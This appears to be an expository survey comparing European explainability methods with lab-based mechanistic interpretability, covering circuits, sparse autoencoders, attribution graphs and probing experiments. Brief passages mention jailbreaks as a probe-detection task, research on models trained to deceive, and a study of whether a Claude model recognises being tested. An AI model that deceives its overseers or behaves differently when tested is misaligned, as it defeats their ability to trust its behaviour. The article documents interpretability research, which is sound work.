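# Relevance propagation, B-cos networks and diagnostic classifiers: European explainability research and its distance from mechanistic interpretability

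## What the four research programmes try to explain

Explainable AI (XAI) is the research field that tries to explain why machine-learning models make the predictions they do. A neural network may sort images or complete sentences very well even though nobody, including the people who trained it, can say why it gave a particular answer. Three of the field's methods come from research institutes in continental Europe. Layer-wise relevance propagation, from Berlin, divides a model's output score among the parts of its input. Diagnostic classifiers, from Amsterdam, test what information a network's internal states contain. B-cos networks, from Saarbrücken, replace a network's basic arithmetic with a variant that lets the computation also serve as an explanation.

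Mechanistic interpretability is a younger programme that tries to find the internal computations by which a network produces its output. It developed mostly at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind and at the research organisations around them in San Francisco and London ("hub labs" for short). In its best-known line of work, researchers look for circuits, small sets of connected parts inside a network that together carry out some behaviour.

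### Networks and transformers

A neural network takes its input as a list of numbers and passes it through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by other numbers, called weights, adds up the products and usually applies a simple non-linear function, such as setting negative results to zero. The results are the layer's activations, which feed the next layer. A single unit with its own set of weights is called a neuron. Training fixes the weights, but the activations differ with every input. The gradient with respect to any number in the network is the rate at which the output would change if that number changed slightly. Training algorithms follow the gradient to adjust the weights, while several explanation methods compute it with respect to the input.

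Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, a list of numbers, for each position in the text. That running vector is the residual stream. Every layer contains an attention module and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), and both add their output to the stream instead of overwriting it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability, write the stream after layer $\ell$ as a plain sum:

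$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right)$$

Here $h_0$ is the token's initial vector, and the other terms are what each module has added. This sum helps researchers explain the final result because they can split it into contributions from separate parts.

Attention moves information between positions. Each attention module has several heads working in parallel. For each position, a head computes a set of proportions over the tokens so far and mixes information from those tokens in those proportions. The MLP works on each position separately, expanding the vector into a larger space, applying a non-linear function and shrinking it again. Normalisation keeps the numbers in a steady range, usually by subtracting a vector's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. The formula above omits it, as Barez and colleagues do for simplicity. Finally, the model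 turns the vector at the last position into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a higher score means a higher probability of coming next.

### One prediction, four questions

Suppose a language model has processed "The keys on the cabinet" and gives "are" a higher probability than "is". The verb has to agree with "keys", but "cabinet" is singular and nearer to the verb, so a model that matched the verb to the latest noun would give "is" the higher probability. Linguists call a noun like "cabinet" an agreement attractor. *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies* (Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg, 2016) contains a slightly different version of this sentence and made subject-verb agreement a standard test for neural networks.

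Linzen and colleagues drew about 1.35 million agreement problems from Wikipedia. They used some of these to train an LSTM, an older kind of network that processes one word at a time and carries a memory forward, to predict whether the missing verb was singular or plural. It was wrong in only 0.83% of cases. That figure is less impressive than it looks, since most sentences contain no misleading noun, and a version that was given only the nouns still got about 95% right. When the last noun before the verb was a misleading one, called an attractor, the full network's error rate rose to 6.5% for singular subjects and 5.4% for plural ones. An LSTM trained only to predict the next word did worse than chance on the harder cases.

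Later results for language models were better. The review *Syntactic Structure from Deep Learning* (2020) describes how Gulordava and colleagues gave LSTMs the beginning of a sentence and compared the probabilities of the singular and plural verb forms. The networks were trained only to predict the next word, and they were highly accurate in English, Hebrew, Italian and Russian. Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *Under the Hood* that this accuracy did not show which components of the network stored the necessary information, or in what form.

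Someone who applies relevance propagation to the sentence asks how much each word contributed to the score for "are". The procedure starts at that score and works backward, layer by layer, dividing it among the units that produced it until it reaches the words. Each word ends up with a relevance score, which is positive if the word counted towards "are" and negative if it counted against. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced the method for images, where it measures how much each pixel contributed to a classification such as "cat". Its central requirement is conservation, meaning that the relevance scores at every layer must add up to the output score. The method carries over to text with little change. In *What is relevant in a text document?* the researcher picks a target class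 and obtains a separate set of word scores for it, so "are" and "is" would each have their own set.

A plausible result would be a large positive score for "keys" and a negative one for "cabinet". That would be informative, but it would not show whether the model had used the fact that "keys" is plural or just the fact that this particular word often appears near "are".

A diagnostic classifier, or probe, takes a different approach to that gap. The researcher runs the model on many sentences, records the activations at a chosen layer and word, labels each record "singular" or "plural", and trains a small separate model to predict the label. If the small model does well on new sentences, the activations contain the number of the subject, though this does not prove that the original model uses that information. Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2017), in *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers'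 Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process Hierarchical Structure*, developed the method after finding that pictures of a recurrent network's activations did not suffice to explain it. They used it to test rival hypotheses about what the network was keeping track of. In the example of the keys and the cabinet, a probe can test whether "plural" is still readable from the model's state after it has processed "cabinet". Giulianelli and colleagues ran this kind of test on an LSTM, and also looked for the point at which the information becomes corrupted in sentences where the network picks the wrong verb.

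Circuit researchers try to identify the parts of a network that produce its behaviour. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) proposed that networks consist of features, which are directions in a layer's activation space that represent something recognisable, and that the weights between features form circuits that researchers can decipher with patient study. For the agreement sentence, they would want to know which components register that "keys" is plural, which carry this information to the position where the model predicts the verb, and what stops "cabinet" from interfering. The resulting explanation is a diagram of parts and connections, which researchers test by removing or altering parts and observing the output.

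Barez and colleagues distinguish two versions of this search. One looks for a set of components that can reproduce a behaviour across a collection of sentences. The other traces how features combine on a single prompt. The single-prompt version closely resembles relevance propagation because it also assigns shares of one output, but to internal features instead of the words in a heatmap.

B-cos research tries to build a model whose choice of "are" would come with its own explanation, rather than to explain the given model. *B-cos Networks* (Böhle, Fritz and Schiele, 2022) replaced the ordinary weighted sums in a network with a new operation. For any given input, the whole network is then equivalent to multiplying that input by a single matrix, so each part of the input makes a definite contribution to the result. Training also pushes the weights to align with patterns that matter for the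 task, which is meant to make the matrix understandable to people. *B-cos LM* (Wang, Rao and colleagues, 2025) applied the design to language by converting and fine-tuning existing models such as BERT. Its main experiments classified texts (news topics, film reviews, hate speech). A B-cos explanation of "are" would give one number per word, much like relevance scores. But it would describe the converted model, whose weights have changed, and the original might choose the same verb in a different way.

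### Post hoc explanation and inherently interpretable models

XAI researchers describe this last difference as one between post hoc explanations and inherently interpretable models. A post hoc explanation is applied to a model that was trained without regard to explanation. An inherently interpretable model has an architecture or training that makes its own computation serve as the explanation. Relevance propagation is post hoc. Bach and colleagues designed it to explain classifiers that had already been trained, and they tried it on an image network that they had not trained themselves. B-cos networks are inherently interpretable in this sense.

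The distinction is mainly about how the model was made, rather than how its explanations are computed. Böhle and colleagues also obtain their explanations by a backward pass through the network, much as post hoc methods do, but they have optimised the network to be explainable under that pass. The argument for doing this is that post hoc methods may give poor explanations because of the models they are applied to. Wang and colleagues attribute the unfaithful and noisy explanations of ordinary language models to developers optimising them for task performance alone. The drawback is that somebody has to train or convert the model first, which doesn't help people who need to explain a system already in use.

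Probes and circuit analysis usually work on finished models too. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) therefore classifies mechanistic interpretability as a post hoc approach within XAI. That classification groups relevance propagation, diagnostic classifiers and circuit analysis together, and leaves out only the B-cos work from Saarbrücken.

Barez and colleagues instead call an analysis mechanistic if it engages with the model's internals and supports causal claims through intervention. Neither a heatmap over the words of a sentence nor a plain probe meets this definition. A probe does qualify if researchers use the direction it has found to change the model's behaviour, as Giulianelli and colleagues did in Amsterdam in 2018. Interest in designing networks to be interpretable also extends beyond Saarbrücken. In 2020, Olah and colleagues hoped it might be possible to train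 networks to avoid neurons that respond to several unrelated things, and the survey by Barez and colleagues has a section on architectures and training methods with such aims. Neither classification separates the European institutes from the hub labs.

### Places and dates

| Programme | Where it began | Founding years | Networks studied first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | Berlin: Fraunhofer Heinrich Hertz Institute (HHI) and TU Berlin | 2015 | Image classifiers |
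| Diagnostic classifiers | University of Amsterdam | 2016–2018 | Small recurrent networks doing arithmetic, then an LSTM language model |
| Circuits | OpenAI, then Anthropic | 2020–2021 | An image classifier, then transformers |
| B-cos networks | Saarbrücken: Max Planck Institute for Informatics | 2022 | Image classifiers |

The circuits work first appeared in the online journal Distill as a series of short articles that invited researchers to examine the roughly 10,000 neurons of InceptionV1, an image classifier, one at a time. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, date the series from March 2020 to April 2021 and credit it with the first public use of the phrase "mechanistic interpretability". Several of the researchers then moved to Anthropic, where Elhage, Nanda and colleagues applied the approach to language models in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (December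 2021).

None of the four programmes began with transformers, and all but Amsterdam's began with images. The Amsterdam researchers came from the study of language and wanted to know whether networks can handle nested structure, so they trained tiny ones on spelled-out sums such as "ten minus (five plus three)". Their interests were in some ways closer to those of later circuit researchers than to those of the Berlin group, which wanted human experts to be able to check a classifier's individual decisions.

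"European tradition" is therefore a label for a set of institutions, not a school with a shared doctrine, and it is only loosely geographical. The 2015 relevance propagation paper lists affiliations in Seoul and Singapore as well as Berlin. *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2016), which summarised the method a year later, had five authors, one of whom worked in Singapore. The agreement test that the Amsterdam researchers used came from Paris and from Bar-Ilan University in Israel.

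Tel Aviv University has been especially important in extending relevance propagation to transformers. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020), which grew partly out of a master's thesis there, cites both the Berlin papers on relevance and work on attention by Willem Zuidema of the Amsterdam group. *XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) adapted relevance propagation to attention and normalisation. Its first and last authors are from Tel Aviv and the other four from TU Berlin. One of those four, Klaus-Robert Müller, also lists an affiliation with the Max Planck Institute for Informatics in Saarbrücken, where Böhle and Schiele developed B-cos networks.

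## How the AI labs look for features and circuits

Olah and colleagues at OpenAI proposed that neural networks consist of features joined into circuits, and that similar features and circuits appear in different networks. They described both ideas as speculative. Much of the AI labs' research since then has been an attempt to make the first idea work for language models.

Their best-studied example was a family of neurons in InceptionV1 that respond to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels, each at a different orientation. Images generated to activate one of these neurons as strongly as possible showed curves, and photographs that activated it strongly contained curves at the expected angle. Rotating the photographs shifted the response to the neuron for the next angle. Each neuron had positive weights from simpler curve detectors, laid out along the shape of the curve, and negative weights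 from detectors with the opposite orientation. The researchers then used their explanation to write the weights of a curve-detecting circuit by hand, and the result behaved much like the original. Rebuilding a circuit this way is a much stricter test than producing a convincing picture, because a badly wrong explanation would have produced neurons that behave differently.

The same network contains a larger, four-layer circuit for dog heads. It detects heads facing left and heads facing right along separate pathways that inhibit each other, then combines them in neurons that respond to either. Olah and colleagues argued that claims about circuits are falsifiable, since anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what happens when they edit its weights. They had less support for the claim that different networks learn similar features. They had found curve detectors in four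 architectures, but called this evidence anecdotal.

### Superposition

Some neurons have several meanings, and researchers call them polysemantic. One neuron in InceptionV1, for example, responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Polysemantic neurons make circuits much harder to read, because the single weight between two neurons with five meanings each stands for 25 possible connections.

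Olah and colleagues saw how this can happen by following a car detector through the network. In one layer, a neuron detects cars by combining wheels at the bottom of an image region with windows at the top. In the next layer, the network spreads the car feature over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. They called this superposition and suggested that it lets a network store more features than it has neurons. This is possible because a space with $n$ dimensions fits only $n$ mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with $n$. The overlap causes little confusion as long as cars and dogs rarely occur together.

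If superposition results from a shortage of neurons, larger networks might need less of it, and their neurons might be easier to interpret. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested this in Tübingen with human participants in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*. They compared nine image models, ranging from 6.8 million parameters (GoogLeNet, also called InceptionV1) to 89 million. Some had trained on about a million images and others on 400 million. The researchers picked 84 units at random from each model. For each unit, participants saw nine images that activated it strongly and nine that activated it weakly, then had to say which of two other images would activate it more, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

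With real photographs as examples, people chose correctly about 80% of the time, whichever model the units came from. They did no better on any newer model than on GoogLeNet, and did worse on the most modern designs. For every model, generated images of the kind Olah and colleagues had relied on helped less than photographs. The 80% figure also depended on an easy test, in which people chose between the most and least activating images in the whole dataset. When Zimmermann and colleagues used slightly less extreme images for two of the models, accuracy dropped sharply, and with generated examples it fell almost to chance.

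The experiment tested individual units, so it isn't evidence against features that are spread across many neurons. Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledged that networks might encode features in some way other than individual units. The models were also much smaller than current language models. But the experiment is good evidence against naming a neuron after the few images that activate it most, because people who had seen those images could not predict its response to more ordinary ones.

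### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to undo superposition. Researchers train this small network on the activations of a larger one, so that it rewrites each activation vector as a combination of a few features from a very large set. If $x$ is an activation vector with $d$ numbers, the standard form has an encoder and a decoder:

$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

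The encoder turns $x$ into a list $f$ of feature activations, which is usually much longer than $d$. ReLU sets negative values to zero, so many features are inactive. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one feature's direction in the original activation space, and the decoder adds up the directions of the active features to rebuild $x$. Training minimises

$$L = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

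where the first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction and the second, known as the L1 penalty, penalises the use of many features. The number $\lambda$ sets the balance between them.

A researcher who trains a diagnostic classifier has to choose a property such as "plural" in advance, whereas someone who trains an SAE gets a list of unnamed features and works out afterwards what each one represents, usually by looking at the texts that activate it. The L1 penalty discourages strong activations as well as numerous ones, so it also shrinks the values of features that should be active. Many variants of the SAE followed, including one that Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues proposed in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* to deal with such problems.

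An SAE describes the state of a network at one point, but circuit researchers also want to know how one state leads to the next. A transcoder has the same encoder-decoder structure as an SAE, but it receives the input of an MLP layer and learns to reproduce that layer's output. Researchers can replace the MLP with the transcoder and read its weights as connections between features, without analyzing the MLP's hard-to-interpret neurons.

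### Activation patching

Interventions provide evidence that a component contributes to a particular answer. The usual one is activation patching, and its standard example is the indirect object identification task. A language model receives "Mary and John went to the shop; John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary", the name that appears only once.

The researcher also prepares a corrupted version, "Mary and John went to the shop; Mary gave a drink to", which changes as little as possible but should continue with "John" instead of "Mary". The model processes both sentences, and the researcher stores its activations. The model then processes the original sentence again, but the researcher replaces one activation, such as the output of a single attention head at the last position, with its value from the corrupted run. The model recomputes everything after that point as normal.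 The researcher usually measures the score for "Mary" minus the score for "John".

Suppose this difference is 3 on the original sentence and −3 on the corrupted one. If patching one head lowers it from 3 to 1, that head has moved the model a third of the way towards the other answer. The researcher repeats this for each component, and those with large effects are candidates for the circuit. The results depend heavily on the choice of corrupted sentence. In this pair only the repeated name changes, so patching will find components that carry information about the repetition. It will miss components that behave the same way in both sentences, such as any that make the model predict a name rather than some other word.

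Patching is also slow because each component needs its own run. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) examines models that each have 234 to 1,188 attention heads and MLP blocks, and at least 229,376 MLP neurons. Researchers therefore often use attribution patching, which estimates all the effects at once from gradients.

### Testing the circuits

To test a finished circuit, researchers replace the signals outside it and measure how well the remaining parts reproduce the full model's output, which they call faithfulness. In a test of this kind, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, represented the published circuit for the names task as 963 connections and found that it gave the same answer as the full model on 99% of new prompts.

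A circuit can be consistent across examples and still reveal little about the task. Li and Subramani studied six tasks, including the names task, addition and school science questions, in five models. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they selected the 10% of components with the highest attribution scores. They defined the task's circuit as the components that appeared in at least half of these selections. When a gradient-based approximation of patching produced the scores, the task circuit typically covered 88.6% of the components selected for a single example, so the circuits were consistent. But disabling a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than disabling another task's circuit. Most of the circuits contained the same large MLP blocks.

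Individual neurons gave the opposite result. Disabling a task's own neurons hurt that task far more than disabling another task's neurons did, but the task circuit typically covered only 3.9% of the neurons selected for one example. The circuits also depended heavily on the method. When Li and Subramani repeated the analysis with a method based on relevance propagation, the two methods' circuits for the same task overlapped less than the gradient-based circuits for two different tasks. These findings mean that a list of important heads and MLP blocks can't explain one particular ability. They don't make the circuits false, since a component that many tasks share may still contribute to each of them.

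Geng and colleagues questioned the faithfulness score. Replacing everything outside a circuit also changes the inputs to the parts inside it, so a circuit might score well because it copes with the replacements. They compared pairs of circuits of the same size to see whether the one with the higher score also did better on new prompts, which for most tasks meant giving the same answers as the full model. Among circuits produced by four automatic search methods, the higher-scoring circuit did worse on new prompts in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method.

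Geng and colleagues also made pairs by swapping parts of known circuits, which removed the search methods from the comparison. On a task about completing a range of years, the error rate was 4.4% when the replacement signals came from other prompts and 53.4% when they were zeros. The mistakes were also larger with zeros. An answer counted as correct if the range ended in a later year than it began. The wrongly favoured circuit was correct less often than its rival by about one percentage point with signals from other prompts, and by over 25 points with zeros. Geng and colleagues then took 100 persistent errors and restored some of the full model's signals, which reversed 96 of them. Because they had selected these cases, the figure doesn't show how many errors have this cause overall. Their measure of the better circuit also involved replacing outside signals, so it doesn't show the true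 mechanism directly. Even so, the results are a good reason to distrust small differences in faithfulness and any ranking based on replacement with zeros.

### How to build an attribution graph

Anthropic's attribution graphs are diagrams of how learned features affect one another and the output on a single prompt. *Circuit Tracing*, by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, introduced them in March 2025. They use features as units because attention heads and MLP blocks each serve too many functions, and single neurons vary too much from one example to the next.

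The first step is to train a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output at that layer and all later ones. If $x^\ell$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, the feature activations $a^\ell$ and the reconstructed MLP output $\hat{y}^\ell$ are

$$a^\ell = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^\ell\, x^\ell), \qquad \hat{y}^\ell = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

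JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The loss has a reconstruction term, summed over layers, and a sparsity penalty:

$$L = \sum_{\ell} \|\hat{y}^\ell - y^\ell\|^2 + \lambda \sum_{\ell}\sum_i \tanh\!\left(c\,\|W_{\text{dec},i}^\ell\|\,a_i^\ell\right)$$

Here $y^\ell$ is the real MLP output, $i$ runs over the features of a layer, and $\lambda$ and $c$ are settings the researchers choose. The tanh function levels off, so a very strong activation is penalized only slightly more than a fairly strong one. Ameisen and colleagues trained transcoders with up to 10 million features for an 18-layer test model and up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. In the largest versions, an average of 88 features were active per token for the test model and 235 for Haiku.

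Next, the researchers replace all the MLPs with the transcoder to get a replacement model. To exclude easy tokens, they compared the two models only on tokens that the original had predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. On these, the largest replacement for the 18-layer model gave the same most likely next token as the original about 50% of the time. Even allowing for the harder tokens, a replacement that differs this often is too inaccurate to explain the original directly.

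Ameisen and colleagues therefore make a corrected copy for each prompt. At every layer and position, they add an error term, the difference between the real MLP output and the transcoder's version. They also freeze the attention patterns and normalisation denominators at the values the original model computed. The corrected copy then reproduces the model's output exactly, but because these corrections guarantee the match, it is not evidence that the copy and the model work in the same way.

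Freezing makes the direct effect of one feature on another linear. The nodes of the graph are the active features, the tokens of the prompt, the error terms and the candidate output tokens. The edge from a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$ has the weight

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the source's activation and $w_{s \to t}$ is the total linear weight of all direct paths between them, through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. If a feature has an activation of 2 and the linear weight is 0.5, it contributes 1 to the target. The weights of all the edges into a feature add up to its input before the threshold. This resembles the bookkeeping of relevance propagation, where freezing has a close counterpart in the rules for transformers.

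Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the next step is pruning. The researchers take the absolute values of the edge weights and rescale them so that the inputs to each node add up to 1. If $A$ now stands for the matrix of these rescaled weights, the total influence of every node on every other, along paths of any length, is

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

The researchers use $B$ to rank nodes by their influence on the output and remove the least important. Pruning typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and reduces the share of the behaviour that the graph explains by about 20%. The pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes, which the researchers label and sort by hand into groups with similar roles.

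One of their examples is the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the 18-layer model completes with "DAG". In the graph, features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" feed into features that promote the first letter of each word, and these feed into features that promote "DAG". The word "National" has hardly any influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it matters mainly through the attention patterns, which the method holds fixed.

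### How well the graphs predict interventions

A graph describes the corrected copy, so the final step is to test the graph's predictions on the original model. The researchers suppress or amplify a group of features and check whether other features and the output change as predicted. When Haiku adds 36 and 59, the graph shows one pathway for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the sum. Suppressing the features for the 6 in 36 disrupted the last-digit pathway and left the size pathway mostly intact, and the model answered 98 instead of 95. Adding 9 to itself would also give a last digit of 8, though the researchers warn against reading much into this. Suppressing the features for the 9 gave 91, which doesn't fit the same pattern.

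They also ran a broader test on 20 prompts. They disabled every feature in each graph in turn, measured the change in the features downstream, and compared these changes with the influence that the graph had predicted. The average rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean that the graph put all the effects in the right order. This is substantial, but the experiments held attention patterns fixed, which makes a feature's direct effects almost certain to match the prediction. Later, indirect effects are a more informative test of the graph, and the results there were worse. One layer after an intervention, changes in the corrected copy and the original pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers.

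The case studies are weaker evidence than the 20-prompt test because the researchers usually changed several features at once, chose the range of layers that gave the largest effect, and often had to push features to negative values before the output changed. These experiments can confirm the rough outline of a mechanism but not the individual edge weights.

### What attribution graphs leave out

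Ameisen and colleagues documented the failures of their method at length, and the most serious one concerns attention. They asked Haiku in which year the Second World War ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. The graph for the answer "B" shows that the model picked up the letter next to the correct option, but not how it identified that option as correct. That step depends on which tokens the attention heads attend to, and the method holds these attention patterns fixed. The researchers write that this makes the graphs essentially useless for some prompts.

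Error terms are another gap, because they influence other nodes but nothing in the graph explains where they come from. When Haiku refused a request for malware written in scrambled spelling, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, and the researchers couldn't trace the refusal to its source. Graphs also show only active features by default, so they miss cases where the model's answer depends on a feature being suppressed.

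The features may be too narrow or mislabelled. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during", but found no feature that was active on all of them. In the addition study, they could check their labels against all sums of two numbers below 100, and they found many mistakes in the labels they had based only on ordinary text examples. Most behaviours can't be checked this completely, so labels for vaguer concepts, such as a harmful request, are probably less reliable.

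Cross-layer features can hide real steps. On a prompt about capitals, a graph built from ordinary transcoders contained a chain of Copenhagen and Denmark features that reinforced one another across layers. The cross-layer graph left this chain out. It was easier to read, but less accurate if the original model also works through such a chain.

### Sparse autoencoders against simple probes

In the same month, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published negative results on SAEs. They argued that if SAEs find the concepts a model uses, they should help with some practical task. The task they chose was detecting harmful intent in requests to a chat model, Gemma 2 9B, including requests disguised with jailbreaks (wording meant to get around a model's safety training). The training data contained 4,046 examples. The main test set had 3,850 examples from different datasets,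 including jailbreaks that did not appear in training and harmless requests that looked harmful.

The researchers compared a linear probe on the model's ordinary activations with probes that could use only one or a few SAE features. The ordinary probe was almost perfect, even on the unfamiliar test set. A single SAE feature was not enough to fit even the training data. About 20 features were enough, but they did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar examples. The researchers had expected the SAE probes to cope better with new data, since a small number of meaningful features should leave less room for accidental patterns. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap between the two kinds of probe. Linear probes also did worse on the SAE's reconstruction than on the original activations, which suggests that the SAE had discarded relevant information.

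Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, objected that the experiment didn't test the main claims for SAEs. Even a perfect decomposition into understandable features might not produce better classifiers, so the result might show a limit of interpretability in general. Marks thought a fairer test would let people use their understanding of the features, for instance by excluding those that reflect an accidental pattern in the data. One of the DeepMind researchers replied that several other failed applications and known defects of SAEs had also contributed to the change of direction, and that such a large gap was still a bad sign. A commenter in the same discussion suggested that the model might have its own concept close to "harmful intent", and that SAEs should therefore be compared with other methods on how well they predict the model's behaviour rather than human labels.

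The objection is a strong reason not to judge SAEs by this single experiment, but other studies point the same way. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that simple methods could match SAEs even at spotting accidental patterns and poor-quality data, the one use that Smith and colleagues had reported as a success. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, avoided the argument about practical tasks by creating artificial data whose true features they knew. According to the paper's conference version, three of four leading designs found only 7–9% of the true features, although they reproduced about 71% of the variation in the data. Researchers usually judge SAEs partly by how well they reconstruct activations, but an SAE can evidently do that fairly well with mostly the wrong features, at least on artificial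 data.

### Full reverse engineering and the pragmatic turn

In an earlier progress update, Google DeepMind's interpretability team had named two main goals, scaling SAEs to larger models and doing more basic research on them. After the negative results, Smith and colleagues made basic SAE research a lower priority. They planned instead to study models deliberately trained to deceive, models that reason at length before answering, and how training changes a model's internals. They kept SAEs as a tool for exploration and thought others should continue to improve them.

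By the end of 2025 this had become a general policy. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025), a talk by a DeepMind researcher whose team had made the change, uses an example from Anthropic. Researchers there had studied whether a Claude model recognises that it is being tested, and simple steering (adding a chosen vector to the activations to change behaviour) had worked better than more complex methods. The accompanying post, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, recommends choosing a measurable task that stands in for a safety goal, trying the simplest methods first, including prompting, steering and probes, and developing something more complicated only when these fail. Nanda told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that the most ambitious vision for the field was probably dead.

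Full reverse engineering would give a complete and accurate account of how a network computes its outputs. Ameisen and colleagues still describe something like this as the ideal for circuit research, with understandable units and connections that hold for every input. Their own graphs fall short because each is valid for only one prompt. Pragmatic researchers and those who aim for full reverse engineering can share methods, including SAEs and attribution graphs, but they judge them differently. A pragmatic researcher can be satisfied with a crude probe that reliably detects harmful requests. Someone who wants to reverse-engineer the model would also need to know how it represents harm and what it does with that information.

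Critics doubt that success on measurable tasks predicts which research will matter. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argued that nobody could have predicted the practical value of Newton's or Darwin's work. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that interpretability has to compete with methods that ignore a model's internals and need fewer resources, so the work that survives will be whatever improves a score, whether or not it adds to understanding. This is a real risk, but the history of SAEs shows the risk of not testing on such tasks. Researchers scaled SAEs up for years because of their reconstruction scores and plausible-looking features, and only comparisons with simple methods revealed how little practical advantage they had.

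Researchers have not settled on either orientation. Barez and colleagues list both among six current research directions, along with studying how mechanisms form during training, automating interpretability research, and trying to have models explain themselves. They also cover methods that translate a model's activations into ordinary language, and weight-sparse training. Weight-sparse training makes the network itself easier to read, so it has more in common with B-cos networks than with SAEs.

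## Diagnostic classifiers and probing at Amsterdam

Researchers in Amsterdam began training diagnostic classifiers in 2016. These are the same kind of tool as the linear probes that did better than sparse autoencoders in Google DeepMind's test. The Amsterdam researchers went beyond detection and used the classifiers to work out which algorithm a network had learned.

### Two ways to work out a sum

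Hupkes and colleagues trained small recurrent networks to evaluate arithmetic expressions spelled out in words. These networks carry information from word to word in a hidden state, a list of numbers updated at each word. The vocabulary consisted of the whole numbers from −10 to 10, "plus", "minus" and the two brackets, with a pair of brackets around every operation. The training expressions contained one, two, four, five or seven numbers, and the tests included lengths absent from training, up to nine numbers. Gated recurrent units (GRUs), which have gates that control how much of the old state to keep, mostly did well with a hidden state of only 15 numbers. Their errors grew slowly as the expressions got longer.

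Correct answers don't show how a network reaches them, so Hupkes and colleagues wrote down two algorithms that would both give correct answers. The recursive strategy computes the innermost bracket first and stores the unfinished result outside it in the meantime. The cumulative strategy keeps a running total and adds or subtracts each number as soon as it appears. It needs a mode, "add" or "subtract", which flips at every minus sign. When a bracket closes, the mode returns to what it was before that bracket opened.

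The two strategies go through different intermediate values on the expression (8 − (5 − 3)):

| Symbol read | Cumulative: running total | Cumulative: mode | Recursive: current result | Recursive: results set aside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ( | 0 | add | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 8 | add | 8 | 0 |
| − | 8 | subtract | 8 | 0 |
| ( | 8 | subtract | 0 | 0, 8 |
| 5 | 3 | subtract | 5 | 0, 8 |
| − | 3 | add | 5 | 0, 8 |
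| 3 | 6 | add | 2 | 0, 8 |
| ) | 6 | subtract | 6 | 0 |
| ) | 6 | add | 6 | none |

After the 3, the running total is 8 − 5 + 3 = 6. At that point the recursive strategy has computed only 5 − 3 = 2, which it subtracts from the stored 8 when the inner bracket closes.

Each strategy therefore implies a sequence of values that a network following it should track. Hupkes and colleagues recorded the best GRU's hidden state after every word and trained linear models to predict these values from it. They chose linear models to read out what the network had computed without the models doing the arithmetic themselves.

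The results favoured the cumulative strategy. On 5,000 expressions with nine numbers, the predicted values correlated at 0.95 with the true running totals, against 0.52 for the recursive strategy. Some correlation with the recursive strategy is unsurprising, since both strategies begin in the same way and arrive at the same answer. The classifier also identified the mode correctly 98–100% of the time on expressions of up to five numbers, and 93% of the time on expressions with nine.

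The fit was poor for right-branching expressions such as (5 − (2 − (4 − 1))), where the closing brackets all come at the end. This is odd, because these expressions should be easy for the cumulative strategy, since no number follows a closing bracket and the network never has to recall an earlier mode. The predicted values also changed smoothly from word to word, whereas a real running total changes abruptly at each number and stays constant in between. Hupkes and colleagues concluded that the network only roughly approximates the cumulative strategy, and that a version which takes in information more gradually would fit better.

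Hupkes and colleagues' earlier plots of individual units had already suggested a weakness in the method. Two of the 15 units changed sharply whenever the mode switched, but one of them had hardly any direct influence on the predicted answer. A classifier could read the mode from that unit even if the network made little use of it. Hupkes and colleagues also warned that the complex classifiers they expected to need for the network's gates might infer features that the network doesn't use.

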